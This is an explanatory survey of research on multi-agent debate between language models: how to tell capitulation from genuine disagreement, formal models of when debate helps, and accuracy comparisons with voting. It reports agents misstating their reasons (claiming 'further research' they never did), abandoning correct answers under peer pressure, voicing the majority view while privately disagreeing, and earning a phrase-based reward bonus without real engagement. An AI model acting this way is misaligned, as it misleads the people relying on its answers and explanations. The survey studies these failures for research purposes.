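# Capitulation and genuine disagreement in multi-round debate between language models, and structured critique formats as a defence

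## How debate between language models works, and what counts as capitulation

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text so far. It usually picks each piece partly at random, so several runs on the same question can give different answers. A simple way to use this variety is to collect several answers and keep the most common one. Multi-agent debate adds rounds of discussion before that count. Several agents, which may be copies of one model or different models, each answer the question, then read one another's answers and answer again for one or more rounds.

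Such groups usually end in agreement. This is good if the agents found one another's mistakes, but not if some of them simply gave way. The final answer can be the same either way, so telling the two cases apart takes some care.

### The standard procedure

Most later studies build on a procedure from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024, first posted in 2023). The main experiments used three copies of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Each agent first answers without seeing the others' answers, a stage known as round 0. A script then gives each agent a new prompt containing the other agents' answers and reasoning, and asks for an updated response. This step can repeat as often as the budget allows. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer is used.

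Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, express the same steps in symbols. Agent *i*'s response in round *t* is a sample from its model, given the question, its own response from round *t* − 1 and all the other agents' responses from that round. The agents get nothing else, such as a calculator, a search engine or a new document, so any gain has to come from what they wrote or from answering again.

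Du and colleagues hoped that each agent would check the others' reasoning against its own and look for mistakes when their answers differed. Yilun Du told MIT News, in *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models* (2023), that models could improve their answers "by scrutinizing the responses offered by their counterparts". Some of the published transcripts seem to show this. Three agents asked to calculate 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26 first answered 236, −214 and 210. One round later, all three gave the correct answer, 160. No agent had started with 160, so they could not have reached it by voting on the first answers or copying a peer. Debate also beat a plain majority vote in Du and colleagues' tests, but later accuracy tests have often failed to repeat that result.

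In another transcript from the same paper, one agent said the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez was born in Spain and another said Havana. Both then settled on Cuba, each citing "further research", though neither could do research and the only new text each had seen was the other's answer. Du and colleagues note that the agents always converged on an answer when facts were uncertain, as here, but not necessarily on the correct one. They describe the agents as "agreeable" and suspect that training on human feedback made them so.

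How readily agents agree also depends partly on how the experimenter words the prompt. Agents told to treat the other agents' opinions "as additional advice" took longer to agree and reached better final answers on grade-school mathematics than agents asked for a response "based off" those opinions.

### A debater with orders to disagree

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, had nearly the opposite concern, that a single model reviewing its own work cannot get away from its first idea. They called this Degeneration-of-Thought. Once a model has become confident in an answer, further reflection yields no new thoughts, even if the answer is wrong. To show this, they had models either debate or reflect alone for five rounds, judged by hand how often each step contradicted the one before, and found little contradiction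 when models reflected alone.

One of their examples is a circle that rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The small circle makes four turns, because the trip around the large circle adds one to the three that the ratio of the radii suggests. A model reflecting alone rechecked its formula, found no error and expressed confidence in the answer three. In the debate, the opposing agent pointed out the extra turn.

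Liang and colleagues' design has two debaters and a judge, all language models. The affirmative debater gives an answer. The negative debater receives a prompt stating that it disagrees, with instructions to give its reasons and its own answer. After each exchange, the judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If it hasn't, the debate continues until the round limit, when the judge extracts an answer from the transcript. On 200 arithmetic questions designed to mislead, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% after self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. Liang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and two small Vicuna models. They found that the instruction to oppose, which they call "tit for tat", works best in moderation.

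In the procedure of Du and colleagues, agents disagree only if they happen to answer differently, whereas Liang and colleagues write the disagreement into the prompt. An agent told to disagree may well find a good reason, as it did with the circles. But its disagreement isn't evidence that the answer is wrong, because it would have opposed a correct answer too.

A model on its own can also change its answers more readily than the Degeneration-of-Thought diagnosis suggests. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o agents to reconsider their answers without showing them any peer responses, and 37% of the answers changed. The sample explains part of the gap, because it included only questions on which five agents had initially disagreed. The model was presumably unsure of many of them, while Degeneration-of-Thought concerns confident answers. Still, with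 a rate this high, many changes of answer in a debate might have happened without the debate.

### One changed answer, three explanations

Suppose three agents have to multiply 17 by 24. Agent A computes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and answers 408, which is correct. Agents B and C both take 17 × 4 to be 58 and answer 398. All three read one another's work. A then writes that it has reviewed the other solutions and agrees that the answer is 398.

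A may have had second thoughts, and would then have dropped 408 after any request to answer again. It may have followed the majority, two against one. Or it may have read the line "17 × 4 = 58" and accepted it, in which case a bad argument persuaded it. The transcript is consistent with all three explanations. A's own account of the change isn't enough to tell which is right, as the phantom research on Lozano-Perez shows. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, also found that models that switch under pressure rarely mention the pressure when they explain themselves.

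Capitulation means adopting a peer's answer because the peer holds it, without a reason that bears on the question. If A switched because of how many peers gave the other answer, it capitulated. If it accepted the faulty line of working, it made an arithmetic error, which needs a different remedy. Genuine disagreement means keeping a different answer for a reason the agent can state. A would meet this standard if it kept 408 and pointed out that 7 × 4 is 28, so 17 × 4 must be 68. It would not meet it by repeating 408 only because its prompt assigns it the role of opponent. Checking whether an agent changed its answer is therefore not enough to identify capitulation or genuine disagreement.

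When B and C both answer 398, A has some reason to doubt its own answer, and deferring to a majority is often sensible. It is more sensible when the members of the majority reached their answer independently. B and C may be copies of one model with the same weakness at the same step, in which case the second 398 adds almost nothing to the first. Statisticians can measure this with the effective number of independent voters, which is how many independent voters would cancel errors as well as the actual, correlated group does. Two copies that always err together count as one voter. A sees both answers in a debate prompt but cannot tell from it whether B and C reached them independently.

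An experiment can help narrow down why an agent changed its answer when a transcript can't settle it. Hao and colleagues start several parallel runs from the same round 0 answer. In the no-peer control, the agent answers again for the same number of rounds without seeing any peer. In another run it sees its peers' bare answers, and in a third it also sees their reasoning. If A abandons 408 in the no-peer control, reconsidering alone is enough to explain the change. If A keeps 408 there but moves to 398 after seeing only "398" twice, the case counts as strict conformity, which means adopting a peer's answer after seeing only peers' answers, when the same agent kept its own answer in the no-peer control. If A keeps 408 in both of those runs and changes its answer only when it sees the reasoning, the reasoning probably caused the change.

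In Hao and colleagues' main GPT-4o experiment, about 29% of the answers that remained after the control met the test for strict conformity. This measure is the closest available proxy for capitulation, but it is not the same thing, because an agent that sees "398" twice may redo the sum and make a mistake. Hao and colleagues present their categories as patterns of response and make no claim about motives.

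### Which way the change goes

An agent can change its answer from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. Harmful adoption is a change from right to wrong made by taking a peer's answer, as when A moved from 408 to 398. If B had adopted A's 408 instead, that would have been beneficial adoption. A change between two wrong answers does not change the agent's score, but it can still affect the group. If C had started with 388 and then moved to 398, for example, it would have given 398 a majority.

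Whether a model changes to the right answer is a separate question from why it changes. B might adopt the correct answer, 408, only because A and C both hold it. That would still be capitulation, but a test that only counts right and wrong answers would record it as a success.

In this example, A's switch does not change the outcome of the vote, because 398 already led two to one. It now wins three to nil, and all the agents have ended on the same incorrect answer. This is known as wrong unanimity, or "negative agreement" in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025). The split vote was the only sign of a problem, and without it readers have less reason to check the result.

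This group would also have failed if every agent had kept its initial answer, because 398 would still have won by two votes to one. The debate reaches 408 only if B or C changes its answer. Researchers therefore need two measures. Resistance is the share of initially correct answers a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of initially wrong answers it corrects when its peers are right. A model that never changes its answer has perfect resistance and no receptivity, and a debate among such models gives the same result as a vote on their initial answers while taking more computation. Hao and colleagues tried an intervention against adopting peers' answers, regardless of whether those answers were right. It suppressed both harmful and beneficial adoption and brought no detectable gain in accuracy. Yao and colleagues likewise treat both echoing others and stubbornly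 holding a position as failures.

### Fitting in, or taking others as evidence

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from experiments on people. In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one student with seven actors and asked each person in turn, with the student last, which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 trials the actors all named the same wrong line. People judging alone made mistakes on fewer than one in a hundred of these trials, but students in the group did so on about a third. Roughly a quarter of the students never went along with the actors. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reported a similar rate of yielding among 123 students from three universities.

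In interviews afterwards, some of the students who had yielded said they had concluded that the group must be right. Others had known the right answer throughout but had not wanted to seem out of step. In a 1956 monograph, Asch stressed that the students gave their judgments in public, just after "a group of equals" had given a wrong one. When students wrote their answers down instead, they conformed much less.

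In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) criticized earlier investigators for grouping many different things together as "group" influence. They separated normative influence, where a person yields to fit in, from informational influence, where a person yields because they treat others' judgments as evidence. Asking the person again in private helps to tell the two apart. Informational influence normally changes what the person believes, as the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* explains, whereas someone who yielded to fit in may return to their old answer in private.

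In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji et al., 2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo agents with assigned nationalities discussed contentious questions of international relations. Many of the agents went back to their original opinions when asked in private afterwards. An agent is withholding when it states the majority's answer in public but gives a different one in private.

The analogy with Asch's students has limits, because models can abandon correct answers even when the prompt contains no group to conform to. Hu and Qu inserted the sentence "The answer is B" six times, with no speaker attached, where B was a wrong option. Models that had first answered correctly then switched to a wrong answer about two thirds of the time, compared with a tenth after a plain request to double-check. The six models were small open ones with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama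 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families, so the result may not carry over to stronger systems. For models of that size, though, a good part of the apparent effect of peer pressure could be a response to repeated text.

Capitulation can also be compared to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with its user even against a correct answer. Researchers commonly attribute sycophancy to training on human feedback, which can reward agreement. The habit may extend to other agents, because the standard debate procedure delivers their answers in a user message and models have learned to agree with users. This is a conjecture, and one attempt to act on it failed. Wynn and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but the agents switched from right to wrong answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

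Another approach is a structured critique format, which requires each agent's message to contain set parts, such as a claim, the reason for it and a stance on a named claim of another agent. A could then not just report that it now agrees with 398. It would have to state whether it accepts B's claim that 17 × 4 is 58, and why, and anyone could check that line. The format cannot ensure that the reason A gives is the one that changed its answer, because an agent that cites research it never did could also make up a reason.

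## Mathematical models of when debate moves a group towards the truth

Multi-agent debate raises accuracy only if agents move from wrong answers to right ones more often than the other way. To work out when this should happen, researchers have modelled each agent as a simple rule for reacting to its peers and applied the rule over successive rounds. Their conclusions conflict. In one analysis debate adds nothing to a vote, in another it should beat the vote, and in a third the outcome depends on how readily agents voice dissent. The conclusions differ mostly because each rule lets an agent respond to different things in its peers' messages.

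### Counting peers' answers

The simplest rule is in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). An agent's belief is a list of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. An agent with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one has a two-in-three chance of being right. (Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws its answer probabilities each time.) When the agent reads its peers' answers, it adds 1 to an answer's count for each peer that gave it.

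Suppose this agent has two peers, each also right with probability 2/3.

| Peers' answers | Probability | New counts (right, wrong) | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 | (4, 1) | 4/5 |
| One right | 4/9 | (3, 2) | 3/5 |
| Both wrong | 1/9 | (2, 3) | 2/5 |

Weighting each new belief by its probability gives 30/45, or 2/3, the agent's original belief. The expected belief stays the same whatever the numbers. If the counts add up to *S* and the agent's belief in the right answer is *p*, the right answer has a count of *pS*. Reading *n* peers who are each right with probability *p* adds *np* to that count on average and *n* to the total. The expected new belief is (*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*), which equals *p*.

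Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, because its expected value after the next bet is always what the gambler has now. Under Choi and colleagues' rule, a single debate can still end well or badly, but corrections and corruptions cancel out across many debates.

The theorem concerns the average agent, but a vote among independent agents is more accurate than the average agent if the right answer is the single most likely one. As the group grows, the vote becomes almost certain to be right, even if each agent gives the right answer less than half the time. Three independent agents with the counts above would reach the right answer by vote with probability 20/27, or 74%. If the three exchange answers once and each also counts its own, as in Choi and colleagues' version, they all end up with the same counts, which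 can be anything from (5, 1) to (2, 4). The average agent is still right two times in three, but a vote is now right only 72% of the time, because it can't correct a mistake that all the agents share. On this account, debate among copies of one model doesn't improve the average agent and makes the vote slightly less accurate.

The result requires symmetry, meaning that an agent's peers are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the agent itself. Identical agents that all see one another meet this condition. An agent with the counts (2, 1) does not meet it if its two peers are right nine times in ten, and its expected belief rises to 0.76. The peers' expected beliefs fall when they read its answers. If all agents see one another and their counts have equal totals, the gains and losses cancel and the group's average expected belief does not change.

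The symmetry can also break when some agents don't see each other. Choi and colleagues consider three identical agents in a line, each with a belief of 1/2 in the correct answer, where only the first answers correctly. After one round their beliefs are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's belief is now slightly above the average of the three, so it is expected to fall a little in the next round. Such asymmetries raise or lower individual agents' beliefs, but they don't favour the truth.

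The theorem depends on the assumption that an agent uses only its peers' final answers and gives each the same weight. Such an agent could not detect an error like 17 × 4 = 58. To test whether real models behave as if they were only counting answers, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents over five debate rounds. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy barely changed on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings (79.0% to 78.7%), but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic and from 77% to 73% on grade-school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B improved on arithmetic from 63% to 70% between the first two debate rounds.

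These series also seem to begin after the agents have read one another's answers once. Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% on the arithmetic questions when it answered alone, against an average of 54% in debate round 1. If the two figures are comparable, the first exchange lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, a drop that a flat line from round 1 onwards doesn't show. "No change on average" is a fair description of some of these debates but understates the loss of accuracy in others.

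Choi and colleagues then tried to bias the debate towards correct answers. They first used an answer key to fix each agent's answer once it was right, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's formal logic score after five rounds from 50% to 68%. Without a key, they used the previous round's majority as a stand-in for the truth. In one version an agent that agreed with the majority kept its answer, and in the other each agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. These versions raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks after five rounds from 71% to 75% and 76% respectively. This recovered most of the accuracy lost through debate, as a vote without debate had scored 77%.

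### Giving better answers more weight

Weighting answers unequally might help if equal weights are the reason debate fails to move a group towards the truth. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent state its confidence, then weight its answer by that amount instead of counting every answer as 1. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises, as long as confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones.

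If the two peers in the earlier example state a confidence of 0.9 when they are right and 0.6 when they are wrong, the agent's expected belief rises from 0.667 to 0.691. If they instead state 0.6 when right and 0.9 when wrong, it falls to 0.642. The theorem therefore depends on peers being more confident when they are right, but language models are often confident in wrong answers.

Zhu and colleagues tried to create that link through training. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for high confidence in correct answers and low confidence in wrong ones, then trained them to revise their answers after reading their peers' answers and confidence scores. At one point the agents stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and just gave an answer, so the researchers added a bonus for phrases such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical". This brought the discussion back, although an agent can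 earn the bonus without considering what its peers wrote.

Their other proposal changes the answers the debate starts with. They sampled ten answers and picked five that included as many different final answers as possible. At least one of the five was right in 91% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 79% under ordinary sampling, and in 90% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 74%. Raising Qwen2.5-7B's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 1.0 to 1.2 had not produced more distinct answers. Sometimes the model just gave the same answer in Chinese or Korean.

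The theorem behind varied starting answers assumes that a debate is more likely to succeed when it begins with more distinct answers. That doesn't follow from the counting rule, and it may well be false on easy questions. If eight of the ten sampled answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the selection keeps both wrong answers and only three right ones, whereas five answers picked at random would include four right ones on average. In Zhu and colleagues' ordinary debates, the correlation between initial variety and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B. On the full MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, both models scored about two points lower with varied starts alone than with a plain vote.

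The two changes together did better. Qwen2.5-7B reached 93.2% on grade-school mathematics, against 90.8% for a plain vote, and 61.9% on formal logic, against 54.8%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 29.0% to 35.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the training did not include. Part of the gain came from learning to choose between conflicting answers. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version to pick the best answer from a varied set, with no reward for confidence, and on GPQA it came within a point of the full method for both models. Confidence added to the gain on some tests, such as commonsense questions, where the full method was five points ahead for Qwen2.5-7B.

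### Training agents to criticize

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the ability to choose between conflicting answers into the counting rule. After reading its peers' answers, an agent adds them to its counts as before. It also adds a fixed amount of belief, distributed according to its own private assessment of what it read. If this assessment favours the right answer more than the agent's existing belief did, its expected belief in that answer rises.

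Suppose the assessment of the earlier agent with counts (2, 1) is worth one unit and puts 0.8 of that unit on the right answer. This is 0.133 more than the agent's existing belief of 0.667 would have put there. The peers' two answers bring the total count to 6, so the expected belief rises by 0.133 / 6, to 0.689. If the assessment only matches the existing belief, the extra term is zero and the belief is again a martingale.

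Liu and colleagues also derive why long debates bring limited gains. An agent's counts grow each round, so criticism of the same quality changes its belief less each time, and the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar text and their errors become more alike. The effective number of independent voters is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*), where *N* is the number of agents and *r* is the correlation between their answers. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Accuracy should therefore rise early, peak and perhaps decline.

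The mathematics assumes that criticism is useful, so training has to produce useful criticism. The researchers had a model solve a mathematics problem eight times, picked two solutions, and asked it to consider both and answer again. In the more successful version, the two solutions came from the model's most common and second most common answers, in random order. The model received a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, on both its first and second attempts. The comparison model went through similar reinforcement learning on the same problems but never saw pairs of solutions.

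In their main test, five copies of the model debated for one round on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems. The table shows the average accuracy of the majority vote before and after the debate.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote, then after debate | Self-debate training: vote, then after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
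| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |

In the first pair of figures in each row, debate hardly changes the vote, which is close to what Choi and colleagues would expect. After self-debate training, debate improves the vote, and the gain is largest for the largest model. With more rounds, accuracy rose and then declined on three of the four problem sets, in line with the derivation. All the questions were in mathematics, where training can use an answer key, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. Within those limits, this is the best evidence in this group of studies that debate can improve on a vote, because it compares the same agents before and after they talk.

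### Treating peers' messages as evidence

In another model, from Hu and colleagues (2025, a different paper from that of Hu and Qu), debate beats voting without any special training. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main steps. An unobserved "concept", roughly a way of understanding the question, governs what each agent writes. An agent that reads its peers' messages uses Bayes' rule to infer which concept best explains them, and answers accordingly.

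A message can then count for much more than one vote. Suppose an agent starts with equal odds on the right and the wrong understanding of a question. Two peers write vague wrong answers, each 1.5 times as likely under the wrong understanding as under the right one. A third peer writes a careful solution that is four times as likely under the right understanding as under the wrong one. The agent's odds are now 4 to 2.25 in favour of the right understanding, a probability of 64%, although the peers' vote is two to one against it.

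Hu and colleagues assume that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the true concept better than any other, which they call a correct seed. They prove that, given such a seed, expected correctness rises in the next round. Under further technical conditions, the debate's final answer is more likely to be right than the initial vote.

Their account depends heavily on the assumption that agents' responses are independent once the concept is fixed, which lets an agent multiply the evidence from each message as if it were new. In the example, four vague wrong messages would have a combined weight of 1.5⁴, or about 5, and outweigh the careful solution. Copies of one model with a shared weakness could produce all four, and the agent would then give up the truth because of one mistake counted four times. They also assume that agents can tell which response fits the truth best, an ability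 that Liu and colleagues found had to be trained.

Yoa and colleagues regard the two theories as compatible because Choi and colleagues describe groups in which no message stands out, while Hu and colleagues describe groups in which one does. This reading seems sensible, though it leaves open how often a good message stands out to an agent that doesn't already know the answer. Yoa and colleagues propose that a lead agent should answer alone and consult a peer only when the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer suggest doubt.

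### How much dissent a correct minority has to voice

None of these accounts allows an agent to think one thing and write another. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, give each agent both a private belief and a public statement, and let its peers see only the statement. An agent that agrees with the majority of the peers it sees simply states its belief. One that disagrees does one of two things:

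- With probability *c*, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer. It then comes to believe that answer with probability *a*, the internalization rate.
- Otherwise it states its own belief.

An agent that states its own belief may also reconsider, with probability *ρ* times the share of visible peers who disagree with it. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability *r*.

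When nearly every agent in a group is wrong, the group can recover only if the few correct agents become more numerous. A correct agent withholds its view with probability *c* and then loses its correct belief with probability *a*, so the expected loss is *ca*. With probability 1 − *c* it speaks up. Since all its peers disagree, it reconsiders with probability *ρ* and goes wrong with probability 1 − *r*, which adds an expected loss of (1 − *c*)*ρ*(1 − *r*).

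Speaking up also brings a gain. If each agent sees *q* peers, about *q* agents see the correct statement, and each of them reconsiders with probability *ρ*/*q*. On average the statement therefore prompts *ρ* reconsiderations, of which *ρr* end on the right answer. The expected gain is (1 − *c*)*ρr*. Putting the pieces together, the correct minority changes each round by a factor of

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*, where *γ* = *ρ*(2*r* − 1).

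The quantity *γ* is the net rate at which reconsidering corrects beliefs. The minority grows if (1 − *c*)*γ* is larger than *ca*, which is the same as requiring that *c* be below

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the critical rate is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. In a large group, 100 correct believers become 116 after one round if agents withhold 40% of the time, but fall to 83 if agents withhold 70% of the time.

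Withholding alone does not trap a group in this model. If agents never come to believe what they state (*a* = 0), the critical rate is 1, so the minority can recover at any lower rate of withholding. If an agent that reconsiders is no more likely to end up right than wrong, *γ* is zero or negative and a correct minority cannot grow even when everyone is candid. The threshold matters mainly for groups that start out wrong, because a group that has agreed on the right answer stays there when *γ* is positive.

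The most important assumption here is that *r* exceeds one half, so that disagreement leads agents towards the truth more often than away from it. Useful criticism plays much the same role for Liu and colleagues. This assumption gives a true belief an advantage whenever someone mentions it, but conformity can remove that advantage.

### Estimating the threshold from real discussions

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models in August and September 2026: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6-luna, GLM-5.3-flash, Ling-3.0-flash, Nemotron-3-super-120B, Seed-2.0-mini, Gemini-3.8-flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Mixtral-8x22B. Most are much newer than the models in the studies above, though none is among the strongest available in late 2026.

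In the main task, five agents on a hiring panel had to choose between two candidates. A briefing they all read favoured the weaker candidate by three positive findings to one. Further findings were scattered across the agents' private notes, and the panel had to pool them to see that the other candidate was stronger. In each of three rounds, each agent published a recommendation and could share one note. The researchers also asked each agent for an answer that no other agent would see.

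They compared three conditions. In the first, they told agents to answer honestly and that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." In the second, they told agents that the team valued cohesion and that contradicting the group in public was costly. In the third, they gave no instruction on the matter. Withholding was lowest with the honesty instruction and highest with the cohesion instruction. Discussion improved on the majority's initial accuracy by less when a team's estimated withholding rate was higher relative to its own critical rate, and teams with the honesty instruction gained more.

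Models that reason at length before answering withheld less than the others but still exceeded their critical rates. Their private answers moved to the majority along with their public ones, which gave them a high internalization rate and so a low critical rate. The researchers then switched reasoning off in five models and set it to the lowest available level in Gemini-3.8-flash. Withholding did not change consistently, but the gain from discussion rose in all six. In another comparison, the reasoning models tended to share notes that supported their own choice, whereas GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, despite being a weaker model.

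To test whether withholding was a cause, the researchers recorded their predictions and then replaced the public statements of four models. Using the majority's answer for every statement nearly eliminated the gain. Using the agent's private answer helped only GPT-4o-mini, the one model whose public and private answers had differed.

The theory fits the results less closely than the formula might suggest. On two of three other sets of problems, HiddenBench and the medical set MedEInst, gains again shrank as withholding rose above the critical rate. On the third, MuSiQue, where agents had to combine facts from several documents, the relation was unclear. The estimated *γ* was negative throughout, so discussion should not have helped any team overcome a wrong majority, but teams still gained. Across the tests, the formula was better at ranking teams than at predicting how many would recover.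 Teams often recovered because someone revealed a decisive note, which the equations don't account for. The evidence was also weak for the assumption that agents reconsider in proportion to the disagreement they see. When the researchers shuffled the disagreement in the records, they found the expected relation in only a minority of settings.

The measure of withholding also makes the results harder to interpret. It counts any round in which an agent publicly states the majority's answer after privately giving a different one, even if its private answer has since changed. It therefore includes changes of mind as well as cases where an agent's public and private answers differ. For the reasoning models, the shared evidence favoured the majority in most of the rounds counted this way, and an agent that changes its mind for that reason is using the evidence sensibly. The team lacks the note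 that would have changed the balance of evidence, so honesty about evidence may matter more than honesty about the final recommendation.

This is also why the result may not carry over to standard debate, where agents have no private notes to reveal.

### When a slight leaning becomes a consensus

A group can also reach a firm consensus on a question with no right answer if its members share a slight preference. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with equations that physicists use for magnets. In a magnet, each atom tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat knocks atoms out of line. Below a certain temperature, the heat is too weak to prevent alignment, and the whole material becomes magnetic. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition.

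In Okawa's version an agent scores each option by how many visible peers chose it, multiplied by a conformity strength, and adds its own leaning. The higher an option's score, the more likely the agent is to pick it, and a higher sampling temperature makes the choice more random. For two options, let *m* be the share of agents choosing the first minus the share choosing the second. In a large group it changes from round to round according to

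*m*(next) = tanh[(*kz* × *m* + *h*) / *T*],

where *k* is the conformity strength, *z* the number of peers each agent sees, *h* the agents' own leaning and *T* the temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A slight leaning grows into a large majority once *kz*/*T* exceeds about 1.

If *k* is 0.3, *h* is 0.05 and each agent sees five peers, the first option's share of the choices rises from 52.5% to 94% at a temperature of 1, but never exceeds 52% at a temperature of 3. The equation doesn't depend on whether the favoured option is true, so the same process will turn a slight lean towards the right answer into near-unanimity, and will do the same for a common misconception. In groups of three to ten agents, the change is gradual, with no sharp threshold.

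Okawa tested 11 models from the GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3 families on choices with no correct answer, such as picking one of two symbols or deciding whether Jane or John should get a management role. At low temperatures, weak preferences turned into near-total agreement within a few rounds. More realistic tasks gave similar results. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents building share portfolios converged on American companies, and six GPT-3.5 agents judging pairs of answers converged on favouring GPT-3.5's own answers. In both tasks, low temperatures were associated with more bias and worse performance.

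Low temperature has this effect partly without any discussion, because it makes copies of one model more likely to start with the same answer. Growth in agreement between rounds is better evidence of influence. Okawa also used those changes to estimate each model's conformity. DeepSeek V3 had the highest estimate, while the GPT models had negative values, which in the equation means moving away from one's peers. This makes it hard to explain GPT-4.1 Nano's consensus by conformity.

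Mixing models weakened the effect. At a temperature of 1.2, groups of three identical agents (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3) ended with values of *m* between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on how strongly Okawa biased them towards one option. A group with one agent from each model stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Giving copies of one model different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance on the portfolio and judging tasks.

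Okawa's result holds only if agents respond to the sheer number of peers behind an option and temperature adds randomness to their final answers. When Zhu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's temperature, its answers became no more varied, so the second condition did not hold.

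## Accuracy tests: debate against voting and against a single model

Multi-agent debate usually beats a quick answer from a single model. It does much less well against a vote among several independent answers, particularly when both methods use equal computation. The choice of baseline explains much of the conflict between early and later results.

### The early gains and their cost

In 2023, Du and colleagues reported a clear advantage for debate. When their GPT-3.5 agents worked out arithmetic expressions containing six two-digit numbers, a single agent was right 67% of the time, a vote among three agents 69% and a debate among three agents 82%. On grade-school word problems the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%, though debate's four-point lead over voting is within the margin of error. Debate also led on three tests of factual accuracy, for example by 71% to 64% on MMLU, but those tests compared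 it only with a single agent.

The debates took more computation than the votes. Three agents that answer and then revise once make six calls to the model, while a vote among three agents takes three calls. Because larger votes tend to be more accurate, a fairer test would have compared the debate with a vote among six answers.

Comparing debate with voting at an equal number of calls still favours debate, because debating agents use extra tokens to read one another's work. Suppose a question is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and each answer is 300. Six independent answers take 2,400 tokens in all, of which the model writes 1,800. In a debate with three agents and one revision, the model also writes 1,800 tokens, but each agent has to reread the question and all three first answers, which brings the total to 5,100. The amount of reading grows roughly with the square of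 the number of agents. *iMAD* (2025) reports that debate usually takes three to five times as many tokens as a single agent. Those tokens could instead go to more votes or longer reasoning, so debate is worth using only if it does better than those alternatives.

### Better baselines

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions, including medical exams, graduate-level science and chess. It compared three debate systems with several methods that involve no debate, including self-consistency and Medprompt. Self-consistency takes a vote among independent answers from one model. Medprompt shows the model worked examples, randomizes the question and then combines several answers.

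On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Medprompt scored 65% and Du and colleagues' procedure scored 64%. Self-consistency and a single agent both scored 60%, and Liang and colleagues' design with an opposing debater scored 58%. No method scored highest on all seven question sets.

These are the best scores each method reached over many settings, such as the number of agents or the wording of the prompt, so they favour methods with more settings to try. Smit and colleagues also chose the settings for each question set using only the results on other sets of the same kind. With those settings, every method except Liang and colleagues' beat a single agent on the medical questions, and self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest. On the general questions, only self-consistency and Liang and colleagues' design beat a single agent. Smit and colleagues conclude that debate may be hard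 to tune, and is not necessarily worse. In some tests, they got debate to outscore all the other methods by adjusting how strongly the agents were told to agree.

Smit and colleagues also show why improvement during a debate can be a misleading measure. Du and colleagues' procedure gained the most between the first and last rounds, but its final scores were close to those of the other systems, so it had probably started from worse answers. In Liang and colleagues' design, the final answer was less accurate than the first debater's opening answer. Smit and colleagues attribute this to the opponent, which has to contradict the opening answer even when it is correct.

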